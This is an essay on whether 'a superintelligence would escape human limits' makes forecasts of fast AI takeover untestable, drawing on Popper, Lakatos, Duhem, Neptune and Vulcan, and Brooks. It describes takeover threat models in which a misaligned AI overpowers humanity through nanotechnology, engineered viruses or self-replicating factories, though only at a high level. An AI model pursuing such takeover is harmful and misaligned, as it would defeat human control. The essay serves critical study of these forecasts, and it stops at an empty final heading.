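# Does the claim that a superintelligence would escape human limits make fast AI takeover untestable?

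## What does the claim say, and what is it used to answer?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task, from physics to persuasion. No such system exists yet. Many people who study superintelligence worry about AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes this as the risk that a sufficiently advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. A misaligned AI is, roughly, one that pursues aims people did not want it to have. A takeover is fast if the AI gains decisive control within a stated short time after it becomes superintelligent, anything from days to a few years.

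People who agree that AI takeover is a danger still disagree about how fast it would happen. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, debates the question at length with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose essay "Takeoff Speeds" he objected to. Much of the disagreement in such disputes is about the physical world. An AI might get some way by hacking computers or persuading people, but many imagined routes to takeover also require it to control laboratories, factories, robots and power plants. These take time to build, which a critic can cite as a reason to doubt that a takeover would be fast.

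The argument usually starts with a forecast that a superintelligence would take control within, say, six months. The critic answers that this looks far too short, because a new factory takes a year or two to build, robots have spread slowly, and laboratories still depend on people to carry things between benches. The defender keeps the six-month forecast and replies that humans did all of that. Humans sleep, wait for permits, think slowly and overlook better designs. The defender says a superintelligence would do none of this, so the record is little evidence of how slow it would be.

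That reply is the no-human-limits claim. It may well be true, but the defender could give it without anyone finding out what the factory was actually waiting for, and it would have worked just as well if the factory had taken ten years. Whether this is a fault in the sense meant by the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos depends on exactly what the defender has claimed, and people have claimed rather different things in nearly the same words.

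### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The argument is older than the current AI boom. In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published an essay against the idea that a machine smarter than people would transform the world almost at once. He called the idea "thinkism" and traced it to "a confusion between intelligence and work". *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, quotes much of the essay.

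Kelly thought smarter-than-human machines were probably possible and expected them to speed up science, but he denied that thinking alone gets results. Nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading every paper about cells, because the answer isn't in the papers. Someone has to run the experiments, which can go no faster than the cell's metabolism allows. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation doesn't get around the problem, he thought, because someone has to check the simulation against the real thing, in what he called calendar time. So he expected no "instant discoveries the minute, hour, day or year" such an AI appears.

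*Think Twice* answers partly with history. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet microscopes good enough to reveal cells came only in the seventeenth century. If people can have what they need for an invention and still take that long to make it, then people cause some of the delay in science. That seems right to me, and obvious even without the historical examples, but they don't show how much of the delay in, for instance, a modern study of ageing is due to people.

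The reply also lists ways to speed up experiments: run them faster, use less material, choose them better, and run many at once. One screening machine it describes tested 1,536 chemical compounds simultaneously. This is a serious answer to part of Kelly's worry, but if a treatment takes a year to show its effect, 1,536 parallel trials still take a year. For the slowness of cells themselves, the reply offers two possibilities that it doesn't demonstrate: chemical networks could imitate cellular processes at higher speed, and defeating ageing may not require a full understanding of cells.

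The reply then argues that a lesser intelligence cannot place definite limits on what a higher one can achieve, except perhaps the laws of physics. This argument does not depend on cells, colliders or any other example Kelly might have picked. To its credit, the reply applies the point in both directions, treating high confidence that a superintelligence would achieve biological immortality as no better founded than high confidence that it would fail. This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict when such things will happen.

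### Two comments from 2025

*Think Twice*'s author claimed only that superintelligence was likely to be "a fairly big deal" when announcing it on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. A later dispute on the forum was more quantitative. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated how quickly automated factories could build more automated factories, with doubling times of about a year at first and eventually days or weeks. Some LessWrong readers found this slow, though most people would find it startlingly fast.

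One of them, whom another participant calls Thomas, wrote that the essay seemed "systematically too slow" and underrated superintelligence. He objected to its use of animals such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, to put an upper bound on how fast self-copying machines could multiply. He asked why evolution should have found the best possible doubling time. His argument resembles the claim that a superintelligence would escape human limits, except that the limit he rejects is evolution's. One of the essay's authors conceded that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but added that the estimate could err in either direction, since fruit flies may lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* similarly accepts that biological growth proves physical things can double very fast, but questions whether the analogy carries over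 to AI.

Another commenter went further and asked what a superintelligent AI would need in order to bootstrap nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the molecular scale. The commenter suspected the answer was "1 lab and a few days", which would make the rest of the analysis "mostly irrelevant". The inference is sound, because an AI that had working nanotechnology within days would have little use for a robot factory that doubles every year. But the conclusion depends on the suspected answer being right, and the commenter gave no calculation to support it.

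The same commenter did give an argument when pressed by someone who thought a shortage of computing power might hold the AI back. The commenter argued that even clumsy nanotechnology, which works only in a vacuum or at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, could copy itself until it filled a beaker and then run about a billion experiments at once. Any serious bottleneck would therefore have to come earlier, which means that even clumsy nanotechnology would have to be very hard to design. This improves on the bare suspicion because it names a condition under which the suspicion fails. Some people think the condition holds. According to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an experienced engineer can often get a new circuit board right the first time because the chips on it behave very predictably, but nanomachines have no such ready-made parts.

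The essay also assumed AI workers only as capable as top human experts, as one of its authors pointed out in the thread. Both commenters were therefore largely substituting a more powerful AI, which the essay's numbers were not meant to cover.

A reader from the opposite side objected that mines take more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility decision, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 for construction. The author gave a more useful response this time, asking how much of the later delay was red tape and how much faster the work could go with crews on site day and night and ten times the money. This response turns the human-limits idea into a question, and answering it requires working out how much each cause contributes to the delay.

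### Human-bound, method-bound and law-bound delay

Suppose a company needs a concrete floor for a new factory hall, and the first machine stands on it ninety days after the company decides to build it. Sixty-two of those days go to waiting for a permit, waiting for a contractor who is busy elsewhere, and nights and weekends when nobody works. Those sixty-two days are human-bound delay, which is time lost to human labour, organisation, regulation or thinking speed.

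The company spends the other twenty-eight days waiting for the concrete to harden, which is the usual period for reaching its design strength. This delay is method-bound, meaning that the process takes that long however intelligent the builder is, but a different process might avoid the delay. The company could have bought slabs that a plant had already cured with steam, used a fast-setting cement, or built the floor out of steel.

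No method could remove all of the delay. Tonnes of material have to reach the site and stop without breaking, and heat has to escape from whatever reaction binds the material together. This law-bound delay is the shortest time the laws of physics would allow any process to take. For a factory floor it is probably very short, and nobody has much reason to calculate it.

The observed time is T = H + M + L, where H is the human-bound part, M the method-bound part and L the law-bound part. Most of the difficulty is with M. We can attribute the twenty-eight days to the chemistry of cement or to humans' failure to find a better floor. A defender who prefers the second description can move all of M into H, since humans chose every method now in use. "Human limits" then covers all ninety days except for a physical remainder that nobody can state, though the defender has learned nothing new about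 concrete.

The claim has some basis, because people do miss better methods, as the balloon shows. But the possibility of a better floor doesn't mean a superintelligence would find, test and install it within six months. The replacement also has delays. Steam-cured slabs need a curing plant, and a new cement might crack in its third winter, so Kelly's point about calendar time applies here too.

### The weak, middle and strong readings

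On the weak reading, the no-human-limits claim means only that humans are not the fastest possible agents. This is hard to deny, since humans have often exceeded their own usual speed. *Think Twice* puts the rate of innovation during the Second World War at three to four times the pre-war rate, though it admits that the figure is subjective. But the weak reading would be true even if a superintelligence needed eighty-five days for the floor instead of ninety, so it does not imply a fast takeover.

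On the middle reading, a superintelligence could remove a stated share, s, of each delay. A job that took time T would then take (1 − s)T, so the work would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Removing half the delay would double the speed, and removing 90% would multiply it by ten. The wartime estimate corresponds to removing between 67% and 75%.

Forecasts of very fast takeover require far more than that. One LessWrong commenter interpreted Yudkowsky as saying roughly that human scientists might develop nanotechnology in thirty years, and that a superintelligence, which does research several orders of magnitude faster, would take a few days. If "a few" means three, the speed-up is about 3,650-fold and removes 99.97% of the time. That figure is extreme, but it still belongs to the middle reading, because someone could go through the steps of such a project and look for more than three days of waiting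 that no available method would remove.

The strong reading is that a superintelligence would avoid whatever delay anyone observes. On this reading, the defender works out the share of a delay caused by human limits from the forecast, without examining the delay itself. The ninety-day floor already fits inside six months, so hardly any of it has to be attributed to human limits. A mine that took fifteen years fits only if about 97% of that time is removed, so the defender supposes that human limits caused 97% of it. A thirty-year project would get a higher figure. The remark about one lab and a few days comes close to the strong reading on its own, but the argument about the beaker brings it closer to the middle reading. The principle that lesser minds cannot set limits for greater ones is almost the same as the strong reading, apart from its "perhaps" about physics.

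These readings are easy to confuse, because "a superintelligence wouldn't have our limits" can express any of them. When challenged, a defender can fall back on the weak reading, which is plainly true, and then go on dismissing factories and mines as if the strong reading had been established. Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat an unproven 99.97% as if it were zero. A six-month forecast requires a particular share of the delay to disappear, and we can't work out that share from the fact that humans are slow.

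## When does an added hypothesis make a theory untestable?

When a prediction fails, scientists often keep the theory and add an assumption that explains the failure. An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption that someone adds to a theory so that it yields, or avoids, a particular prediction. A defender of fast takeover adds one by blaming slow factories on human limits. Adding one isn't a fault in itself. Astronomers found Neptune, for example, because someone had proposed an unseen planet to save Newton's theory of gravitation. But some additions immunize a theory, meaning that they protect it from refutation without adding anything testable. Philosophers have spent more than a century trying to say which additions do this, and they still disagree.

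### A failed prediction refutes a bundle of assumptions

The difficulty goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself, because nobody can derive a prediction from it without assuming many other things, including how the instruments work. If a theory X and the other assumptions Y together imply a result that doesn't occur, then X and Y can't both be true, but either could be the false one.

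One of his examples concerns polarized light, whose waves vibrate in a single direction. F. E. Neumann had a hypothesis about what that direction was. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a polarized beam crossing its own reflection should produce light and dark bands. Wiener ran the experiment, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also assumed that the light's intensity is measured by the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone who used the average potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and still agree with Neumann.

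Duhem showed only that X might survive a failed prediction, not that someone can always find a replacement for Y that makes everything fit. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum and others misread him on this point. Poincaré had to find a specific measure of intensity that agreed with what Wiener had seen, because blaming some other assumption would not have been enough.

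Duhem also thought some rescues were more reasonable than others. When a falling body doesn't accelerate quite uniformly, physicists keep their law of free fall and blame air resistance. He approved of this because such corrections had worked so often. But physicists had also believed for thousands of years that light travels in straight lines, and for a while they attributed exceptions to various causes of error. Eventually they tired of this and gave up the belief, and optics made remarkable progress.

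Duhem thought that scientists tell such cases apart by "good sense", which has no exact rules and doesn't persuade everyone at the same time. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one correction after another, then gave it up when Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water than in air. Biot could have kept adding corrections without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that doing so would have shown a lack of good sense. Duhem was probably right, but his view is little help to anyone still in the middle of such a dispute.

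### Popper's rule for additions

Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, wanted a firmer standard than good sense. He agreed that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is at fault, and he listed four ways to escape refutation: add a hypothesis, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theoretician. He quoted the chemist Joseph Black's remark that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena". Popper found the argument that such escapes are always available "incontestable". He concluded that whether a theory is testable depends on how its defenders treat it as well as on its wording, and that scientists have to decide not to save their theories in these ways.

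In the book's fourth chapter, *Falsifiability*, Popper called a theory falsifiable if it would be contradicted by at least one possible report that a particular thing happened at a particular place and time. He called such reports the theory's potential falsifiers. The theory asserts nothing about the other possible reports, not even that they are true. Popper did not want scientists to drop a theory over one stray report, so he required an effect that others could reproduce.

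Karl Popper's rule is that an auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if adding it makes the whole system more falsifiable. He thought Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, by which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state, easily met this rule. He also allowed some harmless assumptions, such as that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake.

Suppose the owner of a kettle claims that it always boils a litre of water within three minutes, and one evening it takes five. She had assumed, without saying so, that the electricity supply was normal. She could now say that the voltage was low all down the street that evening. That would explain the delay, and a neighbour's record of the voltage could show that she is wrong. But if she says only that something must have slowed the kettle down, no meter reading could count against her, and she could give the same explanation if the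 kettle had taken fifty minutes.

Adding a statement never makes a theory forbid less, because someone who asserts two things is wrong if either of them is false. A theory can forbid less when the new statement replaces an old one. The kettle's owner stopped assuming that the supply was normal, and if nothing definite replaces that assumption, her three-minute claim forbids nothing. She began with X and Y and ended with X and Z, so whether her theory became less testable depends on whether X and Z together forbid less than X and Y did.

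This comparison isn't always simple. The low-voltage explanation rules out some meter readings that her original claim allowed, but it also allows some boiling times that the original claim ruled out. Popper compared theories partly by checking whether one set of potential falsifiers contains the other, and here neither does. Still, almost everyone would easily prefer "the voltage was low" to "something or other".

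"Something or other slowed it down" comes close to what Popper called a strictly existential statement, which says that a thing of some kind exists without saying where or when. His example is "There are white ravens." One white raven would prove it, but no number of black ones could refute it, since nobody can search the whole world, past and future included. Laws of nature, by contrast, can be refuted but not proved. The law of conservation of energy implies that there is no perpetual motion machine, so a single working machine would refute it. Because "there are white ravens" can't be refuted, it is not an empirical statement by Popper's criterion.

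Such a statement can become testable once someone adds enough detail. Chemists had reason to believe that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but they could not find it until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties. They then knew what to look for and discovered hafnium. Popper later inserted the word "isolated" into this passage to make clear that he objected only to existential statements that stand alone. Adding a place and a date also helps, because anyone can check whether there is a white raven in the New York zoo this afternoon.

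### Lakatos's misbehaving planet

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this was still too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his work on scientific method as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos makes the case with an invented story.

A physicist working before Einstein uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, and the planet strays from it. He suggests that an unknown planet, too small for any existing telescope to detect, is pulling it off course. Astronomers later search with a bigger telescope and find nothing. He suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unknown planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. He then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but another satellite finds no field.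 Either he thinks of another explanation or everyone forgets the matter, and he never counts any of these results against Newton's theory.

Lakatos pointed out that Newton's theory rules out the planet straying from its predicted path only if nothing else is influencing the planet. Philosophers call this condition a ceteris paribus clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Observations can refute the combination of the theory and the clause, but the physicist can always give up the clause and keep the theory. Lakatos concluded that some of the most admired theories in science, taken alone, rule out no observable state of affairs.

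The story is also a problem for Popper's rule, because the additions are fairly respectable. The physicist calculates where the unknown planet and the cloud should be, and people go and look. If they had found either, Lakatos says, everyone would have hailed it as a victory for Newtonian science. So the physicist can spend years making testable claims without ever putting Newton's theory at risk, and nobody could see this by examining the additions one at a time.

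For this reason Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust instead. For Newtonians, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, while the number of planets belonged to the belt. Newtonians also had a rough plan for improving the belt, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single planet circling a fixed Sun, then let the Sun move, then added more planets and let them pull on one another. He could see that each model was too simple before any observation forced him to change it.

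A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and observers confirm some of them. It is degenerating if its revisions only accommodate known facts. The physicist in the story meets the first condition for a progressive programme, because he predicts new facts, but not the second, because none of his predictions comes true.

Lakatos also distinguished three senses of "ad hoc", a phrase scientists use for hypotheses they suspect were added only to rescue a theory. In the first sense, a revision is ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, like the kettle owner's "something or other". In the second, it predicts new things that nobody manages to confirm, like the cloud of dust. In the third, it makes successful predictions but has no connection to the programme's plan for developing its theories.

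Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, and he allowed scientists to stay with one as long as they admitted its poor record. This is reasonable, since programmes sometimes recover, but it also means that showing a programme is degenerating doesn't refute it.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where that planet had to be. Le Verrier sent his answer to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September 1846, the first night he looked, Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

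Le Verrier was a little lucky, because he had supposed that the planet was about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the true figure is about 30. But he had told an astronomer where to point a telescope, and finding nothing there would have counted against him. In a passage that Sfetcu quotes, Popper mentions Uranus while describing how people use auxiliary hypotheses to avoid refutation. That fairly describes how the search for Neptune began, but the hypothesis was no worse for having begun that way.

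Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 he reported that it was moving about 38 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory allowed (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to 43. Le Verrier suggested that a planet or a group of smaller bodies orbited inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, wrote to him that he had already seen a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet soon became known as Vulcan.

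Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, during eclipses and on dates when it should have passed in front of the Sun. A few reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and by about 1908 photographs of eclipses had ruled out any single planet big enough to explain Mercury's motion. Other Newtonians blamed dust near the Sun. Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. Nothing in Newtonian physics suggested that number, so his proposal comes close to Lakatos's third sense of ad hoc. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 seconds without any extra body.

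When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, it was about as good a hypothesis as Neptune had been. He used the same method, and astronomers again knew roughly where to look. The main difference was that Neptune existed, so an auxiliary hypothesis can be false without being immunizing. Vulcan could have become immunizing if its defenders had made it smaller and fainter after every failed search. But they could only do this within limits, because Vulcan had to be heavy enough to account for the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

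### The Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction

A harder case comes from an experiment of 1887, in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists then believed that light waves travel. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and let mirrors bring them back together. Suppose the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v in the direction of one arm, light moves through the ether at speed c, and each arm has length d. The round trips then take

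along the motion: t₁ = (2d/c) · 1/(1 − v²/c²)

across the motion: t₂ = (2d/c) · 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Since t₁ is longer than t₂, turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern the beams made where they met. Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size.

George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that anything moving through the ether shrinks in its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, a metre rod would lose about five millionths of a millimetre. If the arm along the motion shrinks by this factor, t₁ equals t₂, which would explain the missing shift. Nobody could check the shrinkage with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink too.

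Popper gave this as his example of an unsatisfactory auxiliary hypothesis, one that had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment. Grünbaum showed that he was wrong. Suppose the arms have different lengths, d₁ along the motion and d₂ across it. With the contraction included, the difference between the round-trip times is

t₁ − t₂ = 2(d₁ − d₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

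This is zero when the arms are equal, but otherwise it depends on the speed v. The Earth's speed through the ether would change as it turns and orbits the Sun, so the pattern should shift slightly over days and months. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike reported an experiment of this kind in 1932 and found no such shift. On Grünbaum's view, the contraction hypothesis, taken by itself, was both testable and false. A defender could still save the hypothesis by adding that moving clocks slow down, which removes the predicted shift.

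Popper conceded the mistake in a later footnote to *Falsifiability*, but he wrote that the contraction is still less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity and so can illustrate degrees of being ad hoc. Some philosophers also dispute Grünbaum's argument. *Independent Testability* objects that practical difficulties prevent the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment from testing the ether theory without contraction, and that if we ignore those difficulties, the experiment becomes a version of Michelson and Morley's. Giovanelli, in *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction*, traces Grünbaum's defence to Hans Reichenbach, who had distinguished the contraction in Lorentz's theory from the one in Einstein's.

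Whoever is right about Grünbaum, critics should be careful with the word "untestable". A hypothesis is untestable only if no test of it exists, and one ingenious experimenter can show that a test does exist. Two years after Kennedy and Thorndike published their results, Popper wrote that the contraction had no falsifiable consequences.

### Immunizing arguments and the trouble with "ad hoc"

Philosophers who study pseudoscience distinguish two ways of protecting a belief. One, called an immunizing strategy, is an argument defenders bring in from outside the belief system. For example, a dowser who fails a controlled test may say the sceptics in the room disturbed him. Sceptics play no part in his ideas about finding water, so he could withdraw the excuse, take the test again and still be a dowser.

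An epistemic defence mechanism, by contrast, is part of the belief system. Someone who believes in a perfect cover-up doesn't need an extra excuse for the lack of evidence, because a perfect cover-up would leave none. They can't withdraw this explanation without giving up the belief. A critic should therefore check whether a theory's defenders could give up the protective claim and still have a theory.

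Even so, the critic needs some way to recognise a bad addition, and people who call a hypothesis "ad hoc" often can't say what they mean. Scott (2011) writes in *Moving Too Fast* that there has been no adequate account of the idea, and Votsis finds much confusion about it in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*. *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018) proposes that ad hoc hypotheses fail to cohere with the theory they are meant to save or with the background theories of the time, and Schindler defends the same proposal in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*. The 2018 book rejects the view that ad hoc hypotheses are simply those that lack testability, independent support or unity, and the view that the label is merely subjective. By the coherence standard, the contraction was not obviously ad hoc, since Lorentz had argued that motion through the ether might alter the forces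 between molecules in the same way as it altered electrical forces.

Physicists call hypotheses ad hoc without first defining the term. Some of them said this of the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain elementary particles can have mass. According to Friederich, Harlander and Karaca, in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the higgs mechanism*, this criticism lacked a clear definition of "ad hoc" but was based on principles that are well founded in the practice of the field. Physicists at CERN have since discovered a Higgs-like particle. A complaint that a hypothesis is ad hoc can evidently be sensible even when the hypothesis turns out to be largely right, so it is more useful to ask narrower questions than whether it is ad hoc.

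### Four questions for any added hypothesis

Popper's test is whether the added hypothesis rules out anything new, and applying it means counting what the defender has withdrawn as well as what the defender has added. If a kettle boils more slowly than expected, the explanation "the voltage was low" rules out certain meter readings, while "something slowed it down" rules out none. The second explanation may still be true, but nobody could find out if it were false, and another slow boil would not be evidence for or against it.

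Can people test the added hypothesis apart from the theory it protects? Galle could see Neptune through a telescope without assuming anything about why Uranus had strayed from its predicted orbit. If the motion of Uranus had been the only sign of Neptune, the only evidence for the planet would have been the motion it was meant to explain. The dispute over Kennedy and Thorndike's apparatus shows that people can disagree about whether a second test is really a different one.

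It also matters whether anyone stated the hypothesis before the trouble arose. Someone who says in advance which conditions would delay a result can't have tailored the list to the delay. But a late hypothesis can still be good. Le Verrier proposed Neptune because Uranus had already strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, discusses the view that successful predictions count for more than evidence people already had. One argument for this view is that predictive success guards against ad hoc hypotheses, but he notes historical evidence against it. A late hypothesis does call for stricter checks on whether it forbids anything and whether anyone can test it separately.

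The last question is whether the hypothesis fits the programme's own ideas. Newtonians already believed that planets pull on one another, so it was more natural for them to suggest another planet than to change the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. This question deserves the least weight of the four, because Vulcan fitted Newtonian physics well but didn't exist, and a correct new idea may fit badly at first.

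Each time Lakatos's physicist asked for another satellite, he would do badly only on the question about timing, because he thought of the dust cloud and the magnetic field after the previous search had found nothing. Le Verrier also proposed Neptune after the observations it was meant to explain, so timing alone doesn't show what is wrong with the physicist's record. Anyone who uses the four questions also has to count how many of a theory's earlier additions have failed.

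## Does the claim rule anything out, and does slow automation count against it?

If a defender predicts takeover within six months and then blames human limits when factories are slow to automate, they are excusing evidence against their forecast. To judge the excuse, we need to know what the original forecast ruled out.

### What a six-month forecast forbids

Some people mean only that a route to takeover within six months exists. That is an existential statement, like "There are white ravens." A successful takeover would prove it, but nobody could refute it by ruling out routes one at a time. If a critic shows that robot factories multiply too slowly, the defender can turn to engineered viruses, then to nanotechnology, and finally to a method only a superintelligence would think of.

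A claim that lists several routes to takeover can still be tested, just as aviation safety can be tested even though an aeroplane can fail in many ways. If a defender lists five routes, critics can examine each one, and the defender should become less confident each time one fails. But critics can't examine a sixth entry that reads "or some other way". That entry deserves some weight, since a superintelligence probably would think of things that people have missed, but nobody can say how much.

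The usual, bolder forecast is that a superintelligence that tried to take control would succeed within six months. Popper would have called this falsifiable, because a superintelligence that tried for six months and failed would refute it. But nobody can observe such a failure until someone builds a superintelligence, and nobody should want to run the test. A defender of the forecast would also need some way to recognise a superintelligence other than by its success. Otherwise a failed attempt would only show that the machine wasn't intelligent enough.

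A claim about something unbuilt can be testable today. An engineer who says that a planned bridge will carry forty tonnes works this out from the strength of steel and the behaviour of beams, which anyone can test before construction starts. If the steel snaps too early in the laboratory, she has lost her reason for saying forty tonnes. We could test the six-month forecast indirectly too, if its defenders derived it from assumptions about things that already exist.

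One such assumption is that a superintelligence would need about as long to build things as people do. Together with the forecast, this implies that no necessary step in a takeover takes people longer than six months. That rules out any takeover that requires a new factory, which takes people a year or two to build. So the defender reasonably drops the assumption, but then has to replace it. Each reading of the no-human-limits claim is a different replacement.

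### The readings and the four questions

On the weak reading, the replacement claim is that a superintelligence would need less time than people do, by some unstated amount. Taken alone, this claim does well on all four questions. It would be false if people already did everything as fast as anything could. Cases unrelated to AI, such as wartime innovation, support it, and people believed it before anyone brought up factories. It also fits easily into a theory about very capable machines. But it doesn't help the forecast much, since it would be true even if the time saved were tiny.

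The strong reading does help the forecast, and it would help any other forecast equally well. Suppose people took time T over a job and the forecast allows time t. The superintelligence then has to remove at least this share of the delay:

s = 1 − t/T

With t at six months, s must be 50% for a one-year job, 98.3% for a thirty-year job, and 99.95% for a thousand-year job. The required share never reaches 100%, so some value of s makes any delay, however long, consistent with the forecast. A defender who works out s this way has replaced an assumption that ruled out many observations with one that rules out none, at least until the superintelligence exists.

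Defenders usually accept that a superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of physics, so critics can look for physical limits on how fast a takeover could happen. Timing a job isn't enough to establish such a limit, because it doesn't show how much of the delay physics required. Critics need a calculation showing that no process could finish the job in time. This is easy in some cases. For example, light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so no superintelligence built on Earth could control that star's planets within six months. There is probably no such simple limit on taking over the Earth.

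The strong reading also fails the question about separate tests, because the only reason to think that human limits caused 97% of a mine's delay is that the forecast requires that figure. Its timing is mixed, since the general idea is at least as old as the replies to Kelly, but the defender supplies the figure for each delay after a critic has mentioned that delay. The strong reading does fit a theory of superintelligence, which is one more reason to give the question about coherence little weight.

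So the strong reading protects the forecast from any contrary evidence. But a defender can drop that reading and still expect a fast takeover, perhaps because they have worked out a quick route to nanotechnology. Similarly, a dowser can stop blaming sceptics in the room and still claim to find water. A critic who points out the problem with the strong reading has removed one defence of the forecast but hasn't shown that the forecast is wrong.

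If nobody says what share s of each delay a superintelligence could remove, the middle reading is no more testable than the strong one, because the defender can raise s whenever a longer delay turns up. Giving s a number makes the middle reading more testable. For example, the factory floor needed ninety days, of which sixty-two were human-bound and twenty-eight were for the concrete to harden. If a defender says that 90% of such delays is removable, eighty-one of those days have to go. Cutting all the human-bound delay removes sixty-two, so the other nineteen have to come out of the hardening, and the floor must be ready for its first machine nine days after the decision to build it.

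Ordinary builders could try this now, using quick-setting cement or ready-made slabs and working day and night, to see whether they finish in nine days. If they do, the defender's 90% has passed a test it could have failed. If the best they can manage is twenty days, it has failed, but only if the defender meant methods builders already know. A defender who meant undiscovered methods can say that a superintelligence would find a better one, and the number no longer guards against the sixth entry on the list. A testable version of the middle reading therefore has to specify both a share and a set of methods.

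With both in place, the middle reading does well on the remaining questions. The defender can write the number down before anyone pours the floor, and the builders can check it without holding any view about AI takeover. This reading also keeps the original reply's sensible point that people waste a lot of time.

### Brooks on technology that resembles magic

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of iRobot and former head of MIT's main AI laboratory, argued in MIT Technology Review in 2017 that the claim is untestable. He started from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic, and imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play music and display pages of his own *Principia*. He wouldn't know how it worked, so he wouldn't know what it couldn't do. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he might not guess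 that it needs recharging, since prisms work forever.

Brooks thought people were in the same position with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do. Nobody knew how to build AGI, so nobody knew its limits, and people began to treat it as if it had none. When he raised doubts, they told him he didn't understand how powerful AGI would be. He answered that this was not an argument. Once people imagine a technology so advanced that it might as well be magic, he wrote, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable".

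That describes the strong reading well. A person could say "you don't understand how powerful it will be" whether a factory took one year or a hundred. But Newton's ignorance could also have led him to rule out too much. He would have been wrong to say that no object so small could let him talk to someone in China. Brooks partly acknowledged this problem when he admitted that he should probably be wary of another of Clarke's laws, that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

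Brooks also went too far with "anything". Someone who knew that energy is conserved could say, without understanding how the phone worked, that it would run down if nobody recharged it. General laws apply even to devices that nobody understands. So people can still make some refutable statements about what even a very mysterious superintelligence could do, if they reason from energy, heat and matter instead of guessing how clever it is.

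His essay also contains evidence about slow automation. Most factories, including new ones, run on programmable logic controllers. These date from 1968, and technicians still program them as though they were networks of electrical relays. Changing how the controls work usually requires weeks of consultants and then teams of tradespeople to rewire the hardware. One big manufacturer of the equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

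These facts are evidence against the view that factories adopt better software right away. They are weaker evidence against the middle reading, because Brooks himself attributed much of the delay to a human limit, owners' reluctance to replace equipment that works. He wrote that it could be done differently in principle but in practice is not. The rewiring is a better example for him, since a superintelligence that wanted to change the controls would still need someone, or something, to move the wires. The work might take far less than the usual number of weeks, but "three upgrades every twenty years" doesn't tell us how much less.

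Brooks made a testable claim about AI that turned out to be wrong. He said that computers able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee had "no chance" of answering simple questions about Frisbees, and AI systems now answer such questions easily. His complaint about magic doesn't depend on that claim.

### A test from an argument about motives

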